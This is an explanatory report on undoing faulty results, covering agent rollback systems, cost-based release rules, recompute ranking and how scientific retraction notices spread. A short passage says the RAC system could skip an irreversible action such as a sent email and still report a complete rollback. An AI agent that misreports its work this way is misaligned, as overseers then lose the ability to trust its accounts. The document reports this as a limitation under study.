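REVISE needs a workflow with defined steps. Many agents decide what to do next as they go, so nobody can write the undo procedure in advance. Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, builds that procedure from a log of the tools the agent has used. When a tool fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, RAC compensates for every completed action in the log, starting with the latest.

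To do this, RAC needs a list of which tools reverse which. A developer can supply the pairs, or a tool's maker can include them in the tool's description. Otherwise RAC uses a language model to find them. If it finds no reversing tool, it treats the action as having no side effects. That is reasonable for a command that only prints text on the screen, but sending an email has side effects even though the email tool has no "unsend" command. Unless someone registers "send a correction" as the matching action, RAC could skip message N and still report a complete rollback.

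In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three attempts and an ordinary agent in none. With GPT-5.4, both failed all three attempts. RAC also cannot do a partial rollback, so after an error in S it would withdraw V and R3 if the same agent had produced all three, even though neither V nor R3 used S.

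Other systems return the agent to an earlier point and let it try again. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working files together at each step. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier point, writes a note about what went wrong, and continues from there with the note added to its context.

One of their tasks shows why it matters which point an agent goes back to. An agent had to repair a program library for astronomical images and make a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It repaired the library but then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which replaced the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that carried on from there made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost its repairs, and none of its 26 new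 attempts met every requirement. AgentRewind went back to just before the catalogue step, which kept the repairs and recovered the files, and then finished the task.

Across 82 engineering tasks, Zhuang and colleagues also removed each part of the system in turn:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
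| Without restoring the agent's context | 65.9% |
| Without the note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than never rewinding. If the context is rewound but the files aren't, the agent is wrong about what its folder contains. Yi and colleagues found the opposite mismatch when they replaced a faulty prediction file but left the agent's state unchanged. AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it can't undo a network request or a message.

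### Keeping the lesson

Rolling back an agent's context deletes what it learned from the failure, but keeping the whole context would bring back the error. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) have the agent keep the goal, general facts about its environment, a history of earlier attempts and an explanation of the latest failure, but discard all claims about its current situation. In the running example, the agent should remember that S counted blank answers as correct, but forget that A leads by six points.

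The system returns to the latest saved point that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, which preserves as much good work as possible. On simulated science experiments with the model DeepSeek-V3, it succeeded in 76.75% of tasks, compared with 67.89% for an ordinary agent. The success rate was 69.37% when the system rolled back without keeping the lesson from the failure, and 70.48% when it kept the lesson without rolling back, so most of the gain came from combining the two.

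The lesson can itself be wrong. Yu and colleagues note that an agent may overgeneralize from one failure and rule out an approach that would have worked. In a research pipeline, an agent might remember "method B isn't worth testing" as a general fact, even though it drew that conclusion from the faulty scores. The lesson would remain in memory after the rollback, so it needs a link to its evidence, as any other claim does.

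### Limits of rolling back an agent

Restoring an earlier state doesn't help if the mistake was already in the plan. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Claude judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it. The agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but no response completely removed the wrong information. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

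The researchers checked by hand the 11 cases in which Claude placed the error later than existing human labels did, but they report no systematic human check of Claude's judgements. The runs also provide little evidence about outside effects, because the agents changed nothing on shared or third-party systems in 92 of them.

Few designs for long-running agents include rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 include any way to roll back. Some of the 27 only restore a stored fact, which is much easier than undoing a payment or a message. The survey also found that agents that correct a stored fact rarely re-examine the summaries and skills derived from the old one. If an agent like this had summarized T in its memory, it could replace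 the table and keep telling people that A leads by six points.

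## Choosing between withholding, recomputing and leaving results in use

After tracing the bug in S to nine downstream items, the team has to decide what to do with them until the rerun finishes. It could halt all work, including R3 and V, which never used S. It could withhold the nine affected items and let everything else continue. If it has the time and money, it could recompute them straight away. Or it could leave some in use with a warning, such as report K, which is probably fine and which people may be waiting for.

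Withholding all nine results is over-invalidation, because C1 and K are sound, but leaving all nine in use means that C2, which is unsound, stays in use too. Better dependency records reduce the problem but can't remove it, because nobody knows which results will change until the rerun is finished.

### Withholding first and releasing later

People repairing a database that has been attacked face the same choice. Liu and Jajodia point out in *Multi-Phase Damage Confinement in Database Systems for Intrusion Tolerance* that a repair program usually blocks a damaged value only after finding it, so the damage keeps spreading during the search.

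One method immediately blocks every value that might be damaged, then unblocks values in stages. Only the last stage depends on the results of the search for damage, so people can use some values again before the search finishes. If the initial block covers all the damage and no later stage releases a damaged value, new transactions can't pick up the damage, so the search can end at the last transaction that committed before the discovery. The drawback is that people temporarily lose access to some good values.

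The research team could first use only file dates and withhold every file written since the bug entered S. That might include R3 and V, which the team would release as soon as the dependency graph showed that they never used S. The team would release K once it had recomputed R2 and found it unchanged. Withholding before tracing suits a project with good records, where tracing takes seconds. Without records, the team might have to withhold all these files for weeks.

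In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems for AI agents by deleting or correcting the source of stored material, or by changing a tool's interface. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected summaries, cached answers and saved skills stayed available to the agent. The paper's own method withdraws everything affected before repairing anything, so none of it stays available if the dependency records are complete.

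### A rule for releasing doubtful results

Acharya and colleagues derive a release rule from two costs. W is the cost of leaving people without a valid result, and I is the added harm of giving them an invalid one. Withholding a result costs W. Releasing it costs nothing if it is valid and I + W if it isn't, because people suffer the harm and still lack a valid result. If p is the probability that the result is invalid, releasing it is cheaper when:

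```
p × (I + W) < W
p < W / (I + W)
```

They set W at 30, half of the 60-unit budget for a run with two outputs, and I at 150, five times W. The threshold is then 30/(30 + 150), or 1/6.

The table applies the rule to three items in the worked example while the team waits for the rerun. The 20% for C1 comes from the earlier calculation in which R3 alone left the claim with an 80% probability. The other two probabilities are assumptions.

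| Item | Probability of error | Expected cost of releasing | Cost of withholding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 5% | 9 | 30 | Release |
| C1 | 20% | 36 | 30 | Withhold |
| C2 | 60% | 108 | 30 | Withhold |

Kumar and colleagues' ledger would keep C1 because R3 still supports it, but the release rule withholds C1 because that support isn't strong enough for these costs. Once the repaired T cuts the probability of error to 11%, releasing C1 costs 20 and the rule allows the release.

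Checking a result first can be better than either withholding it or releasing it unchecked. Acharya and colleagues estimated that their optional checks cost about 2 units, caught 84% of errors and raised no false alarms. C1 has a 17% chance of failing such a check, in which case the team withholds it. If it passes, its probability of error drops to about 4% and the team can release it. The expected cost for C1, including the check, is 12.7. Checking K is also worthwhile because it lowers the expected cost from 9 to 4.7. Checking C2 is not, because C2 would still have a 19% chance of being wrong after passing, so the team would withhold it whatever the result.

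The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm done by an invalid result to the harm done by a missing one. With a ratio of 2, the threshold would be 1/3 and C1 could stay in use. With a ratio of 20, it would be 1/21, just under 5%, and even K would have to wait for a check. Acharya and colleagues tried ratios of 2, 5 and 20 on 477 recorded decisions. Their main risk-guided system withheld results at none of the decisions with a ratio of 2, at 59 with a ratio of 5, and at 399 with a ratio of 20. The right ratio depends on what people will do with the result, so no experiment can determine it.

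### Testing the rule on faulty workflows

Acharya and colleagues used two small scientific workflows to test several ways of deciding what to release. One summarizes published accuracy figures for 28 ways of finding genetic variants, and the other calculates the course of an epidemic. Each has seven steps, with a shared first step followed by two branches of three steps, each ending in an output.

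The evaluation used 60 held-out cases, so each system had 120 outputs to deliver. Ten cases had no fault and ten had a harmless change, such as different formatting. The other 40 were split equally among a silent error in one output, an outdated input, a fault that reached both branches, and a notice of an error that arrived late. A separate program checked the outputs against reference answers afterwards. The faults affected 55 of the 120 outputs, so a team that checked nothing and released everything would have released 55 invalid outputs.

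| System | Valid outputs delivered | Invalid outputs released | Optional checks added | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt everything at the first failed check | 48 | 0 | all built in | 13.00 |
| Hold back only the affected branch | 64 | 0 | all built in | 15.50 |
| Fixed rules, with repairs | 83 | 37 | 0 | 11.07 |
| Risk-guided, using evidence about the output only | 51 | 0 | 235 | 15.80 |
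| Risk-guided, using evidence about its ancestors too | 100 | 0 | 248 | 19.65 |
| Fixed rules, checking everything | 112 | 0 | 359 | 25.17 |
| Fixed rules, checking at random | 101 | 3 | 251 | 21.76 |

Containment, which holds back the affected branch, delivered 16 more valid outputs than halting. Nearly all of the gain came from the 20 cases where a silent error or an outdated input affected only one branch. Halting delivered 5 of the 40 outputs in those cases, while containment delivered all 20 that the fault hadn't reached. When the fault was in both branches, neither system delivered anything. The bug in S is this kind of fault, and containment alone would hold back K and everything else built on S.

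The fixed rules went further and repaired what they could, but they let through 37 invalid outputs. They called for optional checks only if a mandatory check found an error at least half as large as the permitted maximum, which never happened. When the researchers kept the same rules but checked everything, no invalid outputs got through. The checks therefore stopped the invalid outputs, and the risk estimates only reduced how many checks the system needed.

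The better risk-guided system used 31% fewer checks than checking everything, but delivered 12 fewer valid outputs. By the researchers' own figures, it saved about 331 units of work over the 60 cases but lost outputs worth 360, so checking everything was slightly better. It's also unclear whether the risk estimates sent the checks to the right places. Placing about the same number of checks at random let through three invalid outputs, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

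Evidence about ancestors helped in only one workflow, the one for published figures. Without it, the system delivered 2 of 60 outputs there and withheld all 20 from the cases with no fault or a harmless change. With it, the system delivered 51. In the epidemic model workflow, the system delivered 49 outputs with or without the evidence.

### What the language models added

The researchers also tested three open-weight models inside the release system, versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with 24 to 70 billion parameters. The models chose repairs from a fixed menu and reviewed each output before release. None produced a measurable benefit. Llama and Mistral gave exactly the same results as using no model, and Gemma reduced the better risk-guided system's valid outputs from 100 to 84.

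As reviewers, the models approved all 846 outputs they saw, including 132 invalid ones. However, they saw only outputs that had passed every blocking check, and their instructions were to approve such outputs. The experiment therefore tested how well the models picked repairs from a short list, and it provides little evidence about what a stronger model could find if it were free to investigate.

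The experiment is small and artificial. The same team designed the faults and the checks, so the checks may do worse on errors that nobody anticipated. The 60 cases come from only 16 groups, and one workflow uses data from a single study. The researchers added two of the comparisons, one that checked everything and one that checked at random, after they had seen the main results. The better risk-guided system released 106 outputs with no errors found, but even if those outputs were independent, that result would be consistent with a true error rate of almost 3%.

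### Notices that name a version

The better risk-guided system released 106 valid outputs but later retracted six of them by mistake. In these cases it had already found a fault, rebuilt the faulty step and released an output based on the replacement. A notice about the original version then arrived, but it named only the step, so the system withdrew the output built on the replacement. The system that checked everything lost seven valid outputs in the same way and would otherwise have delivered 119.

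In a development run, an injected fault swapped two labels in the source table, yet all seven steps passed their mandatory checks. When the corrected table arrived, the system saved it as a new version and recomputed the six later steps, which changed the recommended setting. A later notice would leave this repair in place if it named the original version, but would undo it if it referred only to "the source table".

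The programming language Go already has notices that name versions. The author of a module (a package of code) can withdraw one version or a range, with a reason:

```
retract v1.1.0            // Published accidentally.
retract [v1.0.0,v1.0.5]   // Build broken on some platforms.
```

When a module's author publishes a notice retracting some versions, Go stops offering them as upgrades and may warn people who use them. The retracted versions should stay available so that existing projects can still build. A published version can't change, so the notice always refers to the same files. Go reads these notices from the module's latest version, so the author usually has to publish a new version to add one, even if it contains no other changes.

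For table T, the team could write a notice such as "T version 1 is withdrawn because S counted blank answers as correct; use version 2". The notice has to list every faulty version. If someone had reformatted the old table and saved it as version 1.1, a notice that named only version 1 would leave the same wrong scores in use.

### What to recompute first

A team with spare computing time can rerun everything affected without ranking it first. Qi and colleagues found that the work their system saved made little difference when their servers were at normal capacity. When they deliberately overloaded the servers, the system completed 5.4% more requests within the time limit than one that reran everything after the first conflict.

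When time is short, a team can rank the reruns by the harm each is likely to prevent per hour:

```
priority = dependents × chance of change × harm per dependent / cost
```

Suppose S had also scored a method that the team later abandoned and another that appears in a draft paper. The chances, harms and costs below are all assumed. The dependents include indirect ones.

| Rerun | Dependents | Chance of change | Harm per dependent | Hours | Priority |
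|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, score of method A | 5 | 90% | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Score of the abandoned method | 12 | 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Score in the draft paper | 2 | 40% | 10 | 8 | 1.0 |
| R2, score of method B | 6 | 5% | 4 | 4 | 0.3 |

Little harm can come from the abandoned method, and R2 probably won't change because method B rarely leaves answers blank. Ranking by number of dependents alone would still put the abandoned method first and R2 second. R2's 5% risk is below the release threshold, so the team could build the new T from the old R2.

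Going down the list doesn't always make the best use of the time. With 12 hours, the team would rerun R1 and the abandoned method, skip the draft paper because it no longer fits in the remaining time, and rerun R2 instead. These three reruns would prevent an expected 22.2 units of harm, whereas rerunning only R1 and the draft paper would take exactly 12 hours and prevent an expected 26.

Missier, Cała and Rathi (2016), in *Preserving the value of large scale data analytics over time*, describe choosing which results to recompute as a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pick the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. Their example is a program that helps diagnose genetic diseases by looking up a patient's roughly 25,000 genetic variants in reference databases. When a database changes, a clinic may not be able to afford to rerun the analysis for every past patient, so it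 wants to pick those whose diagnosis is most likely to change.

The chance that a rerun will change a result is the hardest number to supply, because only the rerun shows whether it does. Missier and colleagues propose estimating it from records of earlier runs. A simple lookup can rule out patients whose disease is unrelated to the updated gene. For the others, predicting whether the new information will overturn or confirm the diagnosis takes medical rules specific to the analysis. The paper describes a design but doesn't measure how good such estimates would be.

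The team also has to decide whether to rerun after every change or wait and handle several together. If the team expects to fix S again tomorrow, waiting saves a rerun, but people have to do without the affected results for another day.

A ranking also has to respect the order of the steps, since the team can't recheck C2 until it has rebuilt T. Zhao and colleagues score each repair as its value minus a weighted cost, then choose the set with the highest total score, where a set must include every repair its members depend on. If rebuilding T had a value of 1 and a weighted cost of 4, and rechecking C2 had a value of 6 and a weighted cost of 1, rebuilding T alone would score −3, but the two together would score 2, so the team should do both. A program can solve this version exactly and quickly, but a fixed limit on the total cost makes the problem much harder.

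Zhao and colleagues tested ways to correct stored material from tool-using agents. Attempting every possible repair restored 48.8% of the items that had one. MEMOREPAIR restored 45.1% at 57% of the repair cost, while a simpler method that ranked repairs by value relative to cost restored 41.2% at 62%. Even when every repair was attempted, more than half of the items stayed withdrawn, so a team that withholds everything first may never be able to restore some of it.

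### Flagging results for review

A team can also leave results in use and ask someone to review them. The *propagate.rs* file in vela_protocol, a software library for storing linked scientific findings, takes this approach. When someone retracts a finding, the code marks the findings that depend on it as "contested" and creates a review entry for each, but withdraws none of them.

The program stops flagging items after three levels to prevent runaway cascades. In the worked example, R1 is one level below S, T is two, C2 is three and Q is four. Retracting S would flag eight of the nine downstream items but miss Q, the decision to drop method B.

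Other rules in vela_protocol limit the number of warnings. A drop in confidence spreads only if the new score is below 0.5, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 triggers no warning, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does. Failed, partial and successful replications all flag the findings that depend on the original result. Successful ones are included because those findings may now deserve more confidence. An inconclusive replication flags nothing.

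Flags can also be reserved for weaker dependencies. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) describes an agent memory system that invalidates items that strictly depend on a withdrawn item, flags items that depend on it weakly, and keeps items that have independent support. The paper scores systems against a shared list of dependencies, because a system that recorded none could otherwise get a perfect score for never breaking one. It measures over-invalidation separately.

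Flagging keeps good results available while people investigate. If a warning halved the harm from an invalid result, the harm, I, would fall from 150 to 75, and the release threshold would rise from 1/6 (about 17%) to 30/105 (about 29%). C1, with a 20% chance of error, could then stay in use until the rerun.

That only works if whoever uses the result sees the warning and acts on it. Reviewers may fall behind if every correction produces dozens of entries, most of them for results that turn out to be fine. A script that reads C1 only as true or false will keep running as if there were no warning, so for that script the threshold is still 1/6 and the team should withhold the claim.

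## What retraction notices achieve in published science

Retraction notices flag unreliable results but leave the people who used those results to check and redo their own work. Papers and the citations between them form a graph. In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) used a January 2024 copy of this graph with 107 million publications and almost 2 billion citation links.

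When a journal decides that a paper is unreliable, it publishes a retraction notice, but the notice does not trigger any recomputation of later work. Scientists who cited the paper have to hear about the notice, work out whether their own results depended on the retracted ones, and redo any that did. Researchers have measured how often this happens, so the literature shows on a large scale what warnings achieve without automatic recomputation.

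### How a notice travels

The journal acts first. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), voluntary guidance from a US standards organization, asks publishers to take these steps, among others:

1. Put "RETRACTED:" in front of the paper's title and a watermark on its PDF.
2. Publish a notice that anyone can read free of charge, and link the notice and the paper to each other.
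3. Send a machine-readable record of the retraction to the databases and archives that hold the paper.
4. Where feasible, inform the people responsible for work that relies heavily on the paper, such as a meta-analysis that includes its data.

The colon in step 1 distinguishes retracted papers from papers with titles like "Retracted Teeth". Only step 4 covers downstream work, and it only informs people. Whoever is responsible for the dependent work decides what to do about it. NISO adds that some retractions require no downstream changes, for instance when a journal has published the wrong version of a paper. A program can't reliably identify these cases, because publishers haven't agreed on a common list of reasons for retraction, and legal restrictions sometimes keep misconduct findings out of the public record.

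Publishers can also report a retraction to Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for publications, but many don't. Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, built its own database to fill the gap, and Crossref acquired it in September 2023. According to EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023), Crossref's own records then contained about 14,000 retractions and the Retraction Watch database 43,000. Together they covered about 50,000, so Crossref's records alone missed more than two-thirds of them.

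According to Crossref's documentation, Retraction Watch updates its database every working day, using publishers' websites, scholarly databases and tips from readers. Crossref now supplies retractions from both publishers and Retraction Watch through one interface, and a field identifies each record's source.

Databases still miss some retracted papers. Mohasel Arjomandi counted 62,735 retracted papers in a copy of the database from October 2026. It lacked another 3,205 papers that PubMed, the US index of medical research, marks as retracted, three-quarters of them with notices from 2024 or later. *Why Retractions Don’t Reach the Papers That Cite Them*, a post by Enago, a company that sells publishing services, describes a wider comparison by Schneider, Lee and colleagues. They found 49,924 publications that at least one of four major databases flagged as retracted, but all four flagged only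 3% of them.

Retraction information finally reaches the reference manager, a program that stores a researcher's sources and formats citations. Zotero's *Retracted item notifications with Retraction Watch integration* describes how Zotero checks a user's library against the Retraction Watch database, marks retracted items, and asks for confirmation if the user tries to cite one. University of Pittsburgh HSLS, a health sciences library service, cautions that some retractions take several weeks to reach the database, and therefore Zotero.

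The delay before the notice is much longer. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) puts the average time from publication to retraction at about 34 months. A warning shown when a researcher cites a paper can't help those who finish their own papers before the notice appears.

Retractions can come too late to keep a trial's data out of systematic reviews, which gather all the evidence on a question. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) found 847 reviews that had pooled data from retracted clinical trials. Of these, 523 came out before any of their trials were retracted, so the reviewers could only have learned of the problem later, by rechecking old references or hearing about it from someone. The other 324 came out after at least one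 of their trials had been retracted, and a check before publication might have caught the problem.

### Citations after a retraction

Retraction seems to reduce citations, although studies disagree about how much. Fairhurst, Torgerson and Mott (2018), in *Assessing the impact of retraction*, tracked the monthly citations of 218 retracted trials from two years before retraction to two years after. Citations fell by 22.9% in the first month, and then by a further 1.9% a month relative to the expected trend. Together, these declines would leave citations at about half the expected level after two years. A matched group of unretracted trials showed no significant fall.

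Mohasel Arjomandi found a decline of similar size in a much larger group of 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021. Before retraction, these papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as other papers from the same journals and years. They received 0.66 times as many in the year after retraction and 0.47 times as many in the year after that. Even then, each retracted paper gained about two new citations a year.

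A 2026 preprint by Studd, Avenell and two colleagues found that retractions and other notices had almost no effect on citations. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* reports that the team examined 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, published expressions of concern (a weaker warning) about 38, attached some other notice to 41, and done nothing about 70. Citations rose and fell in much the same way for papers with and without a notice.

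Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The notices in the preprint appeared an average of five years after the papers were published, and citations of these papers peaked after 45 to 65 months, so any drop caused by a notice would be hard to separate from the normal decline. Also, only 23 of the 102 notices were full retractions.

Publicity may also play a part. Fairhurst and colleagues found that citations of authors with many retractions dropped immediately by 48.2%, while citations of everyone else only declined gradually, by 1.8% a month. *Beyond retractions*, a commentary in the BMJ, quotes an even slower decline of 6.9% a year. Jodi Schneider, who studies the use of retracted research, doubts that the results for one researcher's papers apply generally. The preprint's authors think they do, because the trials appeared in 65 journals. The two broader studies are better evidence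 about the average retraction, but the preprint suggests that a late or mild warning may do very little.

Even when a retraction reduces citations, researchers who still cite the paper seldom treat it as unreliable. Bakker (2025), in *NISO’s Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, estimates that about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction. In 2008, for example, a journal retracted a 2005 trial of omega-3 fatty acids for lung disease because of falsified data. Illinois News Bureau reports that Schneider's team read 112 later citations of the trial in context, and 96% of them didn't mention the retraction. The team also found 2,542 papers that cited at least one of the 148 papers that cited the trial directly. Readers of those 2,542 papers might never see the trial's title or a warning about it.

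### Writing to the authors

If authors don't notice a retraction, someone could tell them directly. Two randomized trials have tested this, with different aims.

Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, wanted authors to correct work they had already published. They found 88 reviews and clinical guidelines that cited as evidence at least one of 27 retracted trials in osteoporosis and neurology. Two researchers separately judged how removing the retracted trials would affect each one. They expected the findings to change in 45 of the 88, and substantially in 39 of those.

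Two of the 88 publications had corrections before the emails went out. For each of the other 86, the team sent up to three monthly emails with details of the retracted trials. It randomly varied whether the emails went to one author or up to three, and whether the journal's editor received a copy. It received replies about 44 publications. Writing to up to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, while copying in the editor made no significant difference.

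A year later, only nine publications had corrections. Even counting the two earlier corrections, at least 34 of the 45 publications whose findings were likely to change were still uncorrected. Neither the extra recipients nor the expected size of the change affected whether a correction appeared. Every group in the trial received emails, so we can't tell how many of the nine corrections would have happened without them.

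*Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, reports a trial of RetractoBot, an automated system designed to prevent new citations of retracted papers. The trial randomly divided 15,921 retracted papers into two groups. The system emailed authors who had cited papers in one group and sent nothing for the other. It delivered 246,749 emails in January and February 2024. The researchers waited three months so that papers already in press could come out, then counted new citations of the retracted papers for a year.

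In a trial that emailed people who had cited retracted papers, the emails had no significant effect on the papers' citation rate (estimated difference −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041). Of the 15,667 people who answered a survey question in the email, 80.6% hadn't known about any of the retractions it listed. But many of a paper's future citations would come from people who hadn't cited it before, and the emails didn't target them. The trial also didn't measure whether anyone corrected an earlier paper. It is therefore weak evidence about whether a warning changes the recipient's behavior, but stronger evidence that warning past users does little to protect future ones.

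### Rerunning the analyses

A meta-analysis is one of the few kinds of published result that outsiders can often recompute, because the paper usually lists the figures from each trial. Xu and colleagues did this for every eligible meta-analysis they could find:

1. They searched 82,398 citations of 1,330 retracted trials for systematic reviews that had pooled the trials' data.
2. Two groups of trained volunteers separately copied out the figures behind each meta-analysis.
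3. Using those figures, the researchers recomputed the original result, which they managed for 3,902 of 4,095 meta-analyses.
4. They removed the retracted trials and ran the same calculation again.

Step 3 ensures that any difference in step 4 comes from the missing trials and not from a different method. The remaining 193 meta-analyses failed at this step, often because the review had reported its data or settings incompletely.

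In a smaller study, Graña Possamai, Cabanac and colleagues (2025) recomputed 166 meta-analyses from 50 reviews in leading general medical journals. The results in the table come from a summary by CRESS, a French research centre where some of the authors work.

| Effect of removing retracted studies | Xu and colleagues | Graña Possamai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical significance changed | 16.0% | 11% |
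| Direction of the effect changed | 8.4% | not given |
| Direction or significance changed | 20.6% | not given |
| Size of the effect changed by half or more | 15.7% (more than half) | 19% |
| New estimate still within the old confidence interval | not given | 96% |

An estimate can change by half and still fall inside its old interval if that interval was wide, so the last two figures for the smaller study are compatible. In at least 15% of the meta-analyses, the estimate must have done both. The original intervals already reflected that much uncertainty, but someone who read only the headline number would have been misled. In 14% of the 50 reviews, removing the retracted studies would have changed the clinical meaning of findings in the abstract.

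Some of the changes in significance may have little to do with the faults in the retracted trials. Removing a trial usually widens the margin of error, so a result near the threshold may lose significance even if the trial was sound. Xu and colleagues didn't remove sound trials for comparison, so the 16.0% includes an unknown number of these cases.

Xu and colleagues put 218 meta-analyses in their most severe category, "substantially affected", mostly because both the direction and the significance of the result changed. This category includes meta-analyses that had no trials left. For example, a review of anaesthesia drugs used eight trials to compare dizziness after droperidol and after a placebo, and all eight have since been retracted. Every trial had been retracted in 205 of the original 4,095 meta-analyses, so most of the 218 may have lost all their evidence without any sign that the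 opposite was true. Pollock calls this undercutting a conclusion, as opposed to rebutting it.

In other cases the remaining evidence pointed the other way. One meta-analysis of four trials compared the fertility drugs letrozole and clomiphene by the number of large follicles they produced. The pooled difference was −0.40, with an interval from −1.68 to 0.89, so it was unclear which drug produced more. Without the retracted trial, the difference was 0.20, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.23, which favours letrozole.

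Small meta-analyses changed most. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high with 10 studies as with 20 or more. In a typical affected meta-analysis, one of six trials was retracted, and the other five kept the result roughly the same. It therefore makes sense to start rechecking with claims that have few other sources of evidence.

### Did most results stand?

He, Zhai and Zhang (2025) replied to the study in *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials*. They point out that the direction or significance of results changed in only about a fifth of cases, so the widespread use of retracted trials doesn't mean that most results are distorted. They also argue that a change in an estimate of deaths should count for more than a change in a minor outcome, and that a guideline may cite an affected review without basing its advice on it.

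The anaesthesia review also compared droperidol with another drug, granisetron, for preventing nausea. Removing the retracted trials left 3 of the 19 trials and changed the risk ratio from 1.36 to 0.94. A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery cited the review but didn't use this result. Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that drew on the 68 reviews with substantially affected results, but they didn't measure how many recommendations would have to change or what happened to patients.

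Xu and colleagues calculate that one retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, but this average covers only the 312 trials that were included in at least one review. Their search found no reviews that included the other 1,018 retracted trials.

Most of the results stood, as He and colleagues say, but nobody could have known which ones without rerunning them. A 20.6% chance of a changed conclusion also exceeds the threshold of about 17% that Acharya and colleagues used in their release rule. By that standard, a meta-analysis that includes a retracted trial should not be used until someone has rerun it, even though its conclusion will probably hold.

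### One program behind five retracted papers

Retractions for software faults are closer to the bug in S. In December 2006 Geoffrey Chang and colleagues retracted three papers in *Science* about proteins in bacterial membranes. They had worked out the proteins' structures from X-ray data, using a program that wasn't part of a standard data-processing package. The program reversed the sign of certain differences in the data, which turned the structures into mirror images of the real ones. The same fault led to the retraction of two papers in other journals.

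One faulty program had processed the data for several papers, just as S scored both methods in the worked example. The results had also passed the usual checks. According to the retraction notice, the team's method of fitting a structure to the data gave reasonable scores even for wrong structures.

The repair went further than most retractions do. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures, moved the faulty files to its collection of obsolete entries, which took them out of use but kept them available for reference. The team recalculated the structures with the correct sign and published new versions in 2007. It could do this because it had the program and its original measurements, and had written the papers itself. In the notice, the team could only express regret for the unproductive research that other scientists had done as a result of the original findings.

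### Citations that an argument rests on

A citation is a much less precise record of dependence than an input to a build step. Authors cite a paper because they used its data, disagree with it, or need it for background. Fu and Schneider (2020), in *Towards knowledge maintenance in scientific digital libraries with the keystone framework*, argue that a retraction calls for re-examining papers that made substantial use of the retracted findings. They call a citation a keystone if the citing paper's argument depends on it.

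To find a paper's keystone citations, someone maps its main argument and checks what each citation contributes to it. Suppose a paper recommends method A because table T shows it ahead, and its introduction mentions report K as another study of method B. The citation of T is the keystone, so if both T and K were retracted, only T's retraction would be a reason to recheck the recommendation.

Fu, Schneider and Blake (2021), in *Finding Keystone Citations for Constructing Validity Chains among Research Papers*, extend the idea to chains of papers in which each one depends on the last. Following only these links would leave out most of the passing mentions among, for example, the 2,542 second-generation citers of the omega-3 trial. It could also trace an error further than most tools do. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research*, traced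 citations up to six steps from retracted papers and noted that existing tools concentrate on direct citations. However, they measured harm as a shortage of later citations, so they didn't establish how many of the distant papers were wrong.

Keystones are still single links, so they can't represent support sets. If either of two studies is enough to support a paper's claim, neither is strictly a keystone, but retracting both would leave the claim unsupported.

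The Feet of Clay detector, by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, searches reference lists for retracted papers but does not judge how a paper uses its sources. By February 2026, it had found 1.12 million papers that cited about 12,000 retracted studies, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Retract papers based on flawed citations,’ urges integrity tsar* (2026).

Cabanac wants authors to be more willing to request the retraction of their own papers when the studies they relied on turn out to be fraudulent. He says many resist because they cited the work in good faith and a retraction would suggest they had done something wrong. One publisher retracted a book chapter on lung cancer two months after publication because 64 of the studies it cited had been retracted or were under an expression of concern. The chapter's authors disagreed with the decision.

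That chapter is an extreme case. Retracting all 1.12 million papers would invalidate far more work than necessary. Even among meta-analyses that included the retracted data in their calculations, about four in five kept the direction and significance of their results, and a paper that only mentions retracted work in passing is much less at risk.

To test whether this kind of flag predicts which papers journals will later retract, Mohasel Arjomandi recorded which of 10.5 million biomedical papers cited work already retracted by January 2024 and followed all the papers until October 2026.

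| References to retracted papers | Papers | Retracted later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,277,289 | 0.035% |
| One | 187,735 | 0.27% |
| Two | 23,200 | 0.51% |
| Three or four | 6,175 | 0.83% |
| Five or more | 1,451 | 0.76% |

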